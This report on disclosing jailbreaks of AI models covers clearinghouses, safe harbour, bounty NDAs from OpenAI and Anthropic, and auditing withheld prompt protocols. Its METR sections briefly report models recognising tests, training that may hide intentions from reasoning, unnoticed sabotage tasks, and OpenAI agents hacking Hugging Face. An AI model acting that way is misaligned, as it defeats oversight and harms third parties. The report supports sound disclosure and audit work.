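CERT/CC is one of the organisations connected to FLARE-AI. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes how FLARE-AI can send a report to VINCE, CERT/CC's platform for software flaws. Specialists there review the report and, if they think disclosure is warranted, arrange it with the affected developers and the companies that build on their models. This would spare an author most of the work when many companies are involved. The connection is so new that it is still unclear how well CERT/CC's methods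 suit a flaw with no conventional patch.

The 2025 proposal by Longpre and his co-authors goes further by calling for an AI Disclosure Coordination Center. The center would inform developers, data suppliers, websites that host models, app makers and government agencies about flaws. It would also set the period before publication for sensitive flaws and handle requests for more time, so a lone researcher wouldn't have to judge whether a large company had a good reason for the delay.

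Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a similar clearinghouse for jailbreaks. It would check submitters' identities, grade the findings with outside specialists, and notify all affected developers and relevant government bodies at once under a limited embargo. After the embargo, it would help researchers publish with credit, pay them from a fund the developers provide, and release statistics on severity and time to fix.

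Those statistics would fill the largest gap in the evidence on jailbreak disclosure. But an organisation that stores working jailbreaks for every leading model would need exceptional security, and one that depends on developers' money may find it hard to criticise them. CERT/CC's long record shows that companies can accept an intermediary, but the US Defense Department funded it when it adopted the 45-day rule.

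The US government opened a different kind of clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July 2026. The law firm Steptoe describes it as a way to use advanced AI to find, prioritise and fix cybersecurity flaws. The executive order behind it covers software vulnerabilities and patches, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Gold Eagle may therefore not accept reports of jailbreaks.

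### Legal exposure and safe harbour

An author can follow the whole procedure and still have broken the developer's rules. According to AI Frontiers, trying to elicit harmful replies violates developers' usage policies. Many terms of service also forbid "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", and Longpre and Appel warn that such phrases, if read broadly, can deter researchers from looking for flaws at all.

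They propose that each developer publish rules of engagement, which set out what testers may do, and offer researchers a safe harbour unless there is evidence that they broke those rules. The value of the safe harbour depends on how clear the rules are. One policy that Piao and colleagues quote prohibits "any actions that could potentially harm our LLM systems". Depending on how cautious they are, researchers might take that to cover every jailbreak or none.

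Piao and colleagues found some form of safe-harbour promise in 67% of company policies that mention AI and 18% of those that don't. But a safe harbour attached to a security programme may not protect someone who reports a jailbreak if the programme excludes jailbreaks. In that case, an author should ask the developer for written permission that lists the models, accounts, kinds of request and dates it covers.

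One company's promise also cannot bind a prosecutor or another company, so HackerOne, which runs reporting programmes for many developers, has sought changes in US law and policy. Cohen and Sherrets write in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure* that the company has supported an exemption from copyright restrictions for good-faith AI research and urged the Department of Justice to extend its protections for good-faith security research to AI research. Researchers who study bias or dangerous advice would benefit most, because their work may not count as security research.

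Some authors may prefer to report anonymously. Only 3 of the 12 reporting systems in Longpre and colleagues' comparison allow this, including Anthropic's security programme and CERT/CC. Anonymity makes it harder to answer the developer's questions or claim credit later. It also may not hide their identity, because the developer of a hosted model may be able to search its records for the conversations in the report and find the account used.

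## What a non-disclosure agreement should cover

Some developers admit researchers to their bounty programmes only after they sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). An ordinary embargo lets the researcher publish once the agreed period ends, but an NDA may have no end date. The developer can sue a researcher who breaks the NDA by publishing without permission, even if the paper contains nothing that would help an attacker.

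### Three contracts that share a name

An author may come across three kinds of NDA, which protect different people.

| Agreement | Who promises silence | Main secrets | Who benefits from the silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty NDA | A tester who reports jailbreaks for a reward | The jailbreak, the developer's test questions, details of its safeguards | The developer, and the public while the jailbreak still works |
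| Evaluator's NDA | An organisation that tests a model for the developer, often before release | The unreleased model, internal documents, test results | Mainly the developer |
| Access NDA | A researcher who wants to see prompts that an author has withheld | The prompts and any dangerous replies | The public, and sometimes the author |

In a bounty, the tester discovers the most dangerous secret and gives it to the developer, whereas an evaluator mostly receives secrets from the developer. Few developers would lend out an unreleased model without a promise of confidentiality, so evaluators usually have to sign some kind of NDA to test it early. But the public relies on the evaluator's report, and an NDA that lets the developer block the report defeats much of the purpose of an outside test.

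Testers sometimes want secrecy too. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic let partner organisations use an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, for defensive cybersecurity. An Anthropic spokesperson quoted by Techzine said the partners had asked for confidentiality because they worried about sharing sensitive findings and becoming targets for attackers. Anthropic later loosened the agreements, and partners may now share findings with other companies, regulators, open-source maintainers, the media and the public if they follow responsible disclosure standards. This is the company's own account, but it shows that a developer can loosen an agreement after people have signed it.

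In an access NDA, the author asks other researchers for confidentiality. DeLeeuw uses a light version, a signed attestation, for the riskiest prompts in BioRefusalAudit. The author has a legitimate reason to restrict the prompts but also an obvious temptation to restrict criticism. An access NDA should therefore let other researchers publish a failed replication, including the number of trials and the success rate, without the author's approval.

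### What three programmes ask of testers

In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made its biology bounty an ongoing private programme, beginning with GPT-5.6, and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. Accepted applicants must sign an NDA. The terms of its July 2025 bounty and of its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, which opened in April 2026, both include the sentence "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA." Completions are the model's replies.

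"Findings" is the broadest word in that sentence. If the NDA covered only prompts and completions, a tester could still say that a jailbreak existed and how long it took to find.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (16 March 2026) pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets past the company's classifiers and makes the model answer a set of harmful biological questions. Participants may tell the public that the programme exists and that they belong to it. They need permission to disclose any jailbreak (even one that Anthropic has fixed), the questions, other participants' identities, details of the models and safeguards, or any other information related to the programme.

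Anthropic keeps much wider rights. It may use, store, share or publish the data that participants submit, indefinitely and with no further obligation to them. Anthropic could therefore publish a participant's jailbreak while the participant still needed permission to mention it.

The published challenges are now about biology, although AI Frontiers describes both bounties as covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's 2025 challenge had ten questions on biology and chemistry, and its April 2026 challenge had five on biological safety. Someone with a chemical weapons jailbreak should ask whether a bounty covers it before signing a non-disclosure agreement.

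Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 has no NDA. The table compares its terms, as AI Frontiers described them in August, with those of the two biology bounties.

| | OpenAI, biology | Anthropic, biology | Anthropic, cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can submit | Accepted applicants | Accepted applicants | Anyone |
| NDA | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reward for a universal jailbreak | $50,000 | Up to $35,000 | None |
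| Publishing after a fix | Covered by the NDA | Only with express consent | Allowed once both sides agree on timing |
| Telling another affected developer | Unclear | Unclear, but consent is probably necessary | Allowed |

A programme without an NDA can still restrict researchers. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which covers ordinary software flaws but not jailbreaks, requires researchers to wait for written notice before telling the public or a third party about a flaw. Anthropic says it supports their right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing, but it sets no deadline for sending the notice. A researcher who publishes before receiving notice could lose the safe harbour. Anthropic kept the same basic arrangement in the rules for its public security bounty in May 2026.

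Researchers who refuse to sign an NDA can still tell Anthropic about a biological jailbreak. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) links to a form for universal jailbreaks that draw out information about biological threats. It mentions no NDA or reward and gives no terms for publication. So, at least in Anthropic's case, Barton-Cooper and Gleave overstate the problem when they write that people outside the bounties have nowhere to report such jailbreaks safely. They are right that nobody has promised these people a way to publish.

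The main change since August is higher pay for software flaws. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that the midpoints of OpenAI's reward ranges for medium, high and critical findings more than quadrupled on average. She mentions no change to the biology bounty or its NDA. An exceptional software flaw can now earn more than three times as much as a universal biological jailbreak.

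### What silence protects and what it hides

Developers have good reasons to ask for some secrecy. The most obvious is to prevent the early release of a working jailbreak. Anthropic's biological questions are also harmful in themselves, and it could not reuse them as a fair test if participants published them. Details of a classifier could help someone get around it.

These reasons justify withholding prompts, dangerous replies and technical details, but not the fact that a tester found a universal jailbreak in March and the developer fixed it in May. AI Frontiers argues that current NDAs protect AI companies' reputations more than they protect the public.

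A broad NDA can also hide good news. Suppose 50 testers each spend 40 hours on a model and only one finds a universal jailbreak. If the NDA bars all 50 from discussing their results, the public never learns that 2,000 hours of skilled work produced one jailbreak, which would be useful evidence about how strong the safeguard is.

Some skilled testers may refuse to take part. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". Readers on the forum Hacker News objected that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 biology bounty would silence participants and leave them no recourse if OpenAI rejected their work. One was interested in the subject but wrote that "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask". AI Frontiers treats this as an early sign that capable testers are opting out. A few forum comments can't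 show how many testers stay away, and OpenAI has not said how many accepted applicants refuse to sign.

Testers who stay away because of an NDA may publish or sell their jailbreaks instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that many people who find jailbreaks publish them on X. Anthropic has warned that, without legitimate and well-paid channels, a malicious researcher may prefer to sell a jailbreak on a black market. An NDA meant to prevent early release could therefore lead to some early releases, though nobody seems to have measured how many.

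In AI Frontiers, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose keeping NDAs but narrowing them to cover full prompts and harmful model outputs. Researchers could describe their work at a high level after a fix, or after a reasonable disclosure period if no fix came. They could also notify government institutions and send the jailbreak to every other developer whose models it affects.

This would remove most of the harmful silence, but a contract would need more detail. The proposal does not define "a high level", so a contract could instead forbid any description that would let a competent reader rebuild the prompt. Developers would also want to protect their test questions and the details of their classifiers, which the proposal does not cover.

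### Clauses to check before signing

The definition of confidential information determines how much the other clauses matter. A narrow definition lists the secrets, such as full prompts, dangerous replies, test questions and documents the developer has marked confidential, while a broad one covers everything connected with the programme. Many ordinary commercial NDAs exclude information that the signer already knew, that is already public, or that the signer later develops independently. An author who has a finished protocol before signing should make sure the agreement contains these exclusions and keep dated proof of what the team already knew. Otherwise the author may sign away the right to publish work the developer had no part in.

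An agreement should also say how long each kind of information stays confidential, rather than set one period for everything. The finding can become public on a fixed date, even if the developer has done nothing. Prompts may need to stay private until every affected developer has a working fix. Test questions can stay secret while the developer still uses them, and instructions for a biological weapon should stay secret permanently.

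The terms may change during that period. Anthropic's disclosure policy applies the old rules to any flaw that a researcher disclosed before an update. Pogorelec writes that OpenAI pays the difference on bounties from the previous 30 days that would have earned more under the new rates. An NDA should likewise prevent the developer from tightening the confidentiality terms after the author has submitted a report. A bounty platform may not provide this protection. HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards*, for example, require researchers to follow the individual programme's policies when disclosing a flaw.

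Publication review can let the developer comment on the draft, ask the author to remove secrets that are on an agreed list, or stop the whole report for any reason. The second option is usually enough, particularly if the developer has a fixed period, such as 14 days, after which the author may publish.

A veto can distort the public record even if nobody lies. Suppose evaluators test ten models and find serious problems in five. The developers approve all five favourable reports but only one of the five unfavourable ones. Readers see one report of serious problems out of six, and might conclude that about 17% of the models have serious problems when the true figure is 50%. An evaluator's contract should therefore apply the same review rules to good results, bad results and tests that found nothing.

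The evaluator should also be free to say who paid for the work, what access the developer provided, and whether the developer reviewed or changed the report. Readers need this information to account for conflicts of interest. Even under a good contract, an evaluator that wants to test the developer's next model may soften its criticism without anyone asking it to.

An NDA should also let the author warn other affected developers and share the prompts with them, because a company can't fix a flaw if it knows only that one exists. The author should be able to send these warnings, and reports to government bodies, without asking permission each time. Otherwise, the developer that signed the NDA could delay them by taking a long time to answer.

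The agreement should include a whistleblowing clause stating that signers may tell a public authority about suspected illegal conduct or a serious danger, or consult a lawyer, without telling the developer. A tester might learn, for example, that a developer has told a regulator about a fix that doesn't exist. Whistleblower laws differ between countries, and many mainly protect employees who report lawbreaking, so they may not cover a volunteer who reports an unfixed jailbreak that breaks no law.

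The agreement should let the tester keep an encrypted copy of the transcripts or give one to an agreed third party. Anthropic tells people who find software flaws not to keep any data they collect, which makes sense when that data may belong to customers. But jailbreak transcripts are the evidence for the result, and a tester who deletes them can't answer a challenge to it or retest the next model. The agreement should also limit what the developer does with the report. Under its security bounty, Anthropic may use and share reporters' data to address vulnerabilities, a much narrower purpose than the research and model development permitted under its biology bounty.

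Finally, the agreement should state the penalties for breaking it. Losing a reward is a reasonable penalty for publishing a working prompt early. Unlimited damages for an accidental leak could ruin an independent researcher, so the agreement should distinguish between accidental and deliberate disclosure and allow time to correct a mistake.

The author may also need a remedy, because the developer usually decides alone whether a submission qualifies. If the developer rejects it, the author should no longer have to keep the finding secret, although the prompts may still need protection. In AI Frontiers, Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest an appeal to an independent expert. The developer could overrule the expert only with its leaders' approval, and would have to include each such case in published statistics.

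### One finding under two agreements

Suppose the researcher with the cooking assistant signs an NDA with its developer, A, on 10 November 2026, before testing any other company's model. On 24 November she finds that the same three requests also make developer B's assistant give temperatures in Fahrenheit in 5 of 20 conversations. A fixes its assistant on 15 January 2027, and she hopes to publish on 1 February. The two invented agreements below illustrate the choices and are not legal advice.

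| Clause | Narrow NDA | Broad NDA |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential material | The prompts, the unsafe replies, and secrets that A has marked in writing | All prompts, replies, findings and communications |
| Duration | Finding: until 1 February. Prompts: until A and B have both confirmed fixes. Unsafe replies: permanently | No end date |
| Publication | A has 14 days to ask for the removal of listed secrets | A must consent in writing |
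| Unfavourable or null results | She may publish both | Both count as findings, so she needs consent |
| Other developers | She may send B the prompts if B agrees to keep them secret | She needs A's consent |
| Government | She may report at any time without telling A | She needs A's consent, unless the law says otherwise |
| Whistleblowing | Explicit exception, including for legal advice | No exception, so she depends on whatever the law provides |
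| Data | She keeps an encrypted copy; A may use the report to study and fix the flaw | She deletes everything; A may use and publish it indefinitely |
| Remedies | She loses the reward for a deliberate breach and has time to correct an accident | A can reclaim the reward and seek unlimited damages |

Under the narrow NDA, the researcher contacts B on 24 November, so B has almost ten weeks to work on a fix before the paper appears. She sends A the draft by 18 January. On 1 February she publishes the failure rates for both assistants and the date of A's fix. If B still has no fix, she leaves out the prompts and any description that would let a reader rebuild them.

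Under the broad NDA, she has to ask A before she warns B. A might agree at once, but it might also refuse or take months to answer, while B's users remain exposed to a flaw that B doesn't know about. She could argue that her tests of B's assistant have nothing to do with A, but she ran them with prompts that the agreement covers, and she would need a lawyer to tell her whether she could safely rely on that argument.

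A could fairly object to the narrow version because, from late November until 15 January, B's engineers would hold prompts that still work on A's product, and A would have no contract with them. B's promise of secrecy reduces this risk. The researcher could reduce it further by first sending B only the prompts needed to reproduce the flaw and withholding any variations until A has finished its fix.

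She could have avoided most of the difficulty by testing B's assistant before she signed. She could then have reported to both companies on the same day, and A's agreement would have had to account for a disclosure she had already made.

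## How an outside auditor checks material the public cannot see

When an author withholds the prompts, a third-party auditor can study them in confidence, rerun the experiment and publish a judgement. Readers still have to trust somebody, but they no longer depend only on the author, who has the most to gain from a striking result.

Auditors have few established rules to follow. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, found no widely adopted norms for AI audits. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a study for the London defence think tank RUSI, found no shared international standard for giving outsiders access to the most advanced models. Both papers concern audits of a developer's own models. Auditing a prompt protocol involves one more party, because the author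 holds the prompts and the developer usually controls the model.

### The steps of an audit

The author and the auditor first write down the claim precisely enough that the audit could show it to be false. "Highly effective" is too vague, so the claim should include the model version, the settings, the kind of request, the scoring rule and the success rate. They should also agree how low the auditor's result would have to be to count against the claim, so that neither can interpret a middling result as they like. The author then hands over a final copy of the protocol, perhaps after publishing a cryptographic code that would expose any later change to the text.

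IAPS's *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems*, a think tank's advice to the US standards institute, recommends that outside examiners have enough access, independence, expertise and resources. Auditors may also need to know the dangerous subject itself. For example, an auditor who knows language models but no biology could count a fluent but useless answer as a success.

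The auditor needs the full prompts, the settings, the scoring code and a log of every run, including runs that the author left out of the paper. The audit should take place during the embargo, before a fix stops the protocol from working, unless the developer agrees to keep the old version available.

Once access is arranged, the auditor repeats a few of the author's cases to check that the set-up works, then tries new cases the author has never seen. New cases are needed because an author who has adjusted a prompt many times may have unintentionally fitted it to the test questions. Developers can do the same to a model. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes a published test on which Claude Opus 4.6 behaved well with the original prompts but worse with paraphrases. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, took this as a sign that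 training had fitted the model to the published wording.

The auditor then tries to prove the author wrong. They check whether the model does the same thing without the protocol, and whether a one-line request works just as well. They also check whether a second reader disagrees with the scores, and whether the log contains many failed runs that the paper never mentions.

To judge the redactions, the auditor can borrow the four tests that METR applies to Anthropic's reports:

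- what kinds of material the redactions cover, and how much of it;
- whether the stated reasons for them are correct;
- whether they strike a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and the public's interest in knowing;
- whether any of the hidden material bears on a point that the auditor disputes.

For a prompt protocol, the auditor should give most weight in the second and third tests to the safety of the people an attack would hurt. The auditor should also try to rebuild the hidden prompts from the public version.

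The published opinion gives the result, the access the auditor had, and the limits. It also needs a date, because findings about a model's behaviour go out of date quickly as jailbreaks and models change, and much faster than findings about how a company is run, as Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) warn in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*.

### Forty successes in fifty runs

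Suppose the researcher with the cooking assistant writes a stronger protocol. She claims it makes a named version of the assistant give a temperature in Fahrenheit in 80% of conversations, and she withholds the prompts. An auditor writes 50 new cooking questions, runs the protocol once with each, and counts 40 successes.

That is also 80%, but another 50 questions would probably give a slightly different count. A confidence interval is a range of true rates that fit the sample reasonably well. For a success rate p in n runs, one standard version (Wilson's) is

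[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.8 and n = 50, the interval runs from about 67% to 89%.

The audit therefore gives strong evidence that the protocol works more often than it fails on this version, for questions of this kind. If the true rate were 50%, the chance of 40 or more successes would be about 1 in 84,000. But the audit can't confirm the 80% figure, since a true rate of 70% or 87% would also fit. Narrowing the interval to about five points either side would take roughly 250 runs. For a dangerous protocol, the extra precision is rarely worth storing 200 more dangerous conversations. If the author had claimed only "more than 60%", 50 runs would have been enough to support the claim.

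The interval allows only for chance. The auditor's other checks could change what the same 40 successes mean:

| What the auditor also finds | Recalculated result | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The author supplied half the questions; the protocol worked on 24 of her 25 and 16 of the auditor's 25 | 64% on new questions (45% to 80%) | It probably works less well on questions she didn't choose |
| The 50 runs were five repeats of each of ten questions | 80% (56% to 93%) | The evidence is weaker than it looked |
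| A second reader rejects six of the 40 successes | 68% (54% to 79%) | The claimed 80% lies just outside the interval |
| Without the protocol, the assistant gives Fahrenheit in 35 of 50 conversations | A gain of 10 points (−7 to 27) | The protocol may do nothing |

In the second row, the 50 runs include repeats of the same question, which tend to succeed or fail together and so add less information than new questions do. If the correlation between repeats is 0.5, the 50 runs give only as much information as 50 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 17, independent runs.

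Suppose none of these problems arises, and the assistant gives Fahrenheit in only 4 of 50 conversations without the protocol. The auditor could then publish an opinion like this:

> In December 2026 we ran the complete protocol on the named version of the assistant, in 50 conversations with questions the author had not seen. It succeeded in 40 (80%; 95% interval 67% to 89%), compared with 4 of 50 without the protocol. We read the prompts, the scoring code and all 200 of the author's transcripts. We asked for her earlier drafts of the prompts and did not receive them. We did not test other versions or other companies' models, and we did not assess how much harm an attacker could do. We agree with the redactions, except that the number of user requests could safely be public. The author paid a fixed fee in advance and could ask us to remove only the text of the prompts.

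Because the drafts are missing, a reader can't tell how many versions the author tried before one worked. That number would help show how easily a stranger could find the protocol.

### What each kind of access can support

Casper and colleagues sort access to an AI system into several kinds. With black-box access, an auditor can send the model inputs and read its outputs. White-box access adds the model's weights, its internal calculations and the ability to retrain it. Grey-box access gives only some of the internal information. "Outside-the-box" access covers material about the model, such as documents, code, training data and the results of the developer's own tests. Hurel and colleagues use three levels, AL1 to AL3, which correspond to black-, grey- and white-box access, with more documentation at each level.

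An auditor of a prompt protocol deals with a slightly different ladder, since the author may be unwilling to hand over even the prompts.

| Access | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only: the author runs the protocol on the auditor's questions and returns the replies | Whether the replies count as successes | Whether the author dropped failures, or used other prompts or another model |
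| Prompts and logs | The success rate on new cases; whether the paper describes the protocol accurately; whether the redactions are reasonable | Why the protocol works; whether a fix stops more than the exact wording |
| Model internals | Whether a fix changed the model or only put a filter around it; whether the dangerous ability is still there | What the author and developer knew, and when |
| Staff and documents | Whether the log is complete; when the developer received the report; who decided what to withhold | How the model behaves, unless the auditor also tests it |

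Prompts and logs are enough to check most claims about a protocol, because the author claims that something works and the auditor can see it work. A developer's claim to have fixed the flaw is much harder to check. Casper and colleagues point out that black-box tests can show that a failure exists by finding an input that causes it, but a limited number of tests can't show that no such input exists. An auditor who sees only outputs might therefore confirm the author's paper in a week and still not know whether the developer's fix works.

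Black-box testing also does not show which part of a system produced the result. If a request fails, the auditor may not know whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked it. The difference matters for jailbreaks because a filter protects only the routes where the developer has installed it.

An auditor with internal access can also retrain a model on a small number of examples. This can bring back abilities that earlier safety training had suppressed, which shows that the model still had them. Casper and colleagues also give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. Reading sample conversations can't settle the question. It would be stronger evidence against pandering if nobody could tell from the model's internal state whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal. The researchers admit that these methods are imperfect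 and that thorough analysis of large models remains an unsolved problem.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) gives more weight to the advantages of black-box access, which is the minimum an informative audit requires, carries fewer risks than stronger access, and works on any kind of model. The paper also argues that the results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice. That claim now looks too strong, because METR, in its review of Claude Opus 4.6, expects that models can recognise artificial test scenarios and worries that this weakens the results. An auditor can reduce the problem by making test conversations look like ordinary ones, but nobody can be sure that a model hasn't recognised the test.

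The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. One sets a minimum, and the other explains what that minimum misses. Under either approach, readers still need to know what access the auditor had, because "an independent auditor found no problems" could mean that the auditor spent an afternoon typing questions into the model or a month examining its weights.

### Security and trade secrets

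Developers have reason to be careful about giving outsiders access. Hurel and colleagues list leaked intellectual property, reverse engineering and tampering among developers' main worries. In February 2023, Meta gave approved researchers its model LLaMA without restricting access to the underlying files, and the full model ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

Hurel and colleagues rated each type of access against dangers such as theft, jailbreaks and accidental exposure. The ability to change a model's internals ranked as the most dangerous overall. Ordinary querying received a medium rating for theft, because someone who collects enough replies can use them to train a copy of the model. Test data and results ranked among the safest things to share overall, but received a high rating for accidental exposure. That rating may matter most for a withheld protocol, since an auditor's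 working files would contain the prompts the author is trying to keep private.

These ratings are expert judgements drawn from three workshops, further consultations and published incidents. The researchers considered only closed models and call the ratings indicative. Google supported the project and has an interest in how much access outsiders get.

Many of the remedies are routine in computer security. Logins expire automatically, the system records each session, and the auditor agrees to report any breach and to destroy the data afterwards. An author could apply them by letting the auditor work on a university computer from which nobody can copy files. The auditor's notes need the same protection, though the university should keep one sealed copy in case someone disputes the auditor's opinion.

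Casper and colleagues describe ways to let auditors test a model's internals without taking the weights away. A developer can let auditors run their calculations remotely on its machines. It can give them a mock version of the model for building tests, then run those tests on the real one. Or it can bring them into a secure room, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors into nuclear facilities. None of these methods is foolproof, since some internal measurements could help an outsider reconstruct the weights. The researchers therefore suggest a process for settling a developer's objections to particular requests.

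They also compare auditors with the developer's own staff, who already see these secrets and whom competitors regularly try to hire. This comparison is a good answer to a developer who refuses all access. It is less persuasive for a very small company or a lone author, because each extra person with the prompts greatly increases the risk.

Developers can also use security as an excuse to withhold access. Casper and colleagues recall that Google, lobbying the European Union in 2021, claimed there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. They call the claim unsubstantiated. A developer who cites security should be able to name the danger and explain why a secure room would not deal with it.

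### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

METR has several times reviewed Anthropic's reports with access to evidence that the public doesn't have. Two of these reports assess sabotage risk, the risk that a model acting on its own contributes to a later catastrophe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) describe the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, as practice for duties that Anthropic's safety policy might later impose. The second covers Opus 4.6. METR has also reviewed part of the broader Risk Report that Anthropic produced in February 2026. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR drew on private evidence from its earlier work and tried to mark each conclusion that depended on that evidence.

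For the Opus 4.6 review, METR received the unredacted report and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and asked the company more than two dozen questions. Anthropic had removed five passages from the public version, citing intellectual property for four and public safety for the fifth. METR judged that publishing any of the five would disadvantage Anthropic somewhat without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk.

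METR also said that one of the four "intellectual property" passages contained none, although it was commercially sensitive. It said the safety label should have mentioned operational security too, and that Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. These corrections are small, but making them required access to more than the public version.

The redactions in the pilot report covered how Anthropic filters training data, how it trains models, how the models differ and how its internal research was going. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) found them justified on balance. It also confirmed that Anthropic had marked every redaction where it occurred, which assured readers that the rest was complete. An auditor of a redacted prompt protocol could easily give the same assurance.

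The answers to METR's questions seem to have mattered more than the hidden passages. During the pilot, Anthropic first said that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure is a concern because it might teach a model to keep bad intentions out of what it writes. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. In 2026, Anthropic told METR privately that one set of experiments had methodological problems and probably overstated the model's ability to carry out a suspicious task unnoticed. METR became slightly less worried about that ability and slightly more inclined to suspect mistakes in the other experiments.

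Some problems were visible without private evidence. Anthropic's report relied on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought that Opus 4.6, given better supporting tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. According to another Anthropic document, five of them had first said this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR thought the follow-up might have put pressure on them. It still agreed with Anthropic that the overall risk was very low but not negligible, though with less confidence than it might have had. METR said it would have been even less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

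METR did not judge whether Anthropic should have included its private answers in the published report. Unlike a redaction, an omission leaves no mark for an auditor to assess. An auditor of a prompt protocol should therefore also ask what the full version leaves out, such as failed runs or a simpler prompt that worked equally well.

Reports also change while auditors review them. METR reviewed a draft from 11 February 2026 and a revised one from 3 March, and removed two significant and six minor criticisms after the revision. It published both reviews and promised another if changes in Anthropic's public version materially affected METR's opinions (METR, 2026). Auditors should identify the exact draft their opinion covers, because otherwise an author could add a bolder claim afterwards and keep the endorsement.

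### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days on OpenAI's premises independently investigating how the agents had behaved. The visit was planned for two days, but the data had gaps and OpenAI invited them back twice. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on 26 August.

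Investigators working inside a company can read records that it would never send out, but they may still not get access to everything. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to an internal research prototype that the company had not intended to release. The investigators could not run that model because OpenAI had shut it down and restricted access after the incident. They could study what the agents had done, but they could not test whether the prototype would do it again under different conditions.

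According to The Decoder, METR later said that investigators conducting a thorough investigation should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. For a deeper inquiry, they would also remove parts of the training data and measure the effect on behaviour. An audit of a prompt protocol normally requires far less, but an auditor would need several of these measures to explain why a jailbreak works or to check that a developer had removed its cause.

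The period covered by the inquiry is unclear because two accounts give different dates. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the same report on another site, gives the dates in scope as 26 June to 13 July. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary with the same title that OpenAI defined the period in scope for the incident as 7 to 13 July. Perhaps the longer period describes the records and the shorter one the attack. An auditor's opinion should give the dates once, with a note of who chose them.

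### What the European code requires

Developers who sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, promise independent external evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources". Where appropriate, this includes access to internal parts of the model and to versions without the usual safeguards. According to Hurel and colleagues, the Code does not define how much access is appropriate, and people disagree about what counts as sufficient. A developer could offer black-box access and an evaluator could ask for the weights, and both could claim to be following the Code.

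Commitment 8 of the Code also requires a form of internal checking. Gomez and colleagues explain that a developer must make someone responsible for assessing how well it manages the most serious risks, and must report the results to its board or an equivalent body. The developer can decide whether employees or outsiders do the work. Employees are less likely than an outside firm to leak secrets but may be less independent. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in combining the two, with a chief auditor inside the company who reports to the board and brings in outside specialists for particular jobs.

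These commitments apply to developers' models. They don't require a university researcher to have a prompt protocol audited, and they give the researcher's auditor no obvious right to see inside a model. For now, both the audit and the access depend on agreement.

### Who controls the auditor

An auditor with excellent access may still produce a misleading opinion if someone else controls the work. Money is the most familiar source of such control. An author who pays for an audit should pay a fixed fee before it starts, so that the auditor earns the same whatever the result. Free services can also give the provider influence. In the investigation at OpenAI, the company covered the cost of the AI models that the investigators used to analyse the records, about $400,000 at its normal prices. Few small organisations could have paid that, so refusing the help would probably have meant a worse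 investigation, but readers should know that the company provided it.

In the United States, as Casper and colleagues describe, financial auditors who register with the official oversight board must follow common standards, and the law requires them to avoid conflicts of interest. AI auditors have no equivalent body. A prompt author could come closer to these rules by asking a journal editor or conference chair to choose the auditor. The author and the developer could each object to a candidate with a stated conflict of interest, but the editor or chair would make the final choice.

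It also matters who chooses the people an auditor interviews. During the pilot review, METR wanted to interview Anthropic employees who had not seen the company's written answers, to check for misrepresentation. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers and let METR contact them and other employees privately. METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but one interview can't reveal much, and people who volunteer may differ from those who don't.

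The power to stop publication is more serious. Under a mutual non-disclosure agreement, Anthropic checked the pilot review before it appeared and changed nothing. For the Opus 4.6 review, Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication. The only change to that review was to one minor criticism, which METR reworded to reveal less about how the model's training had changed. METR reports that none of its major conclusions depended on the missing detail. It wants future agreements to allow redactions but no veto.

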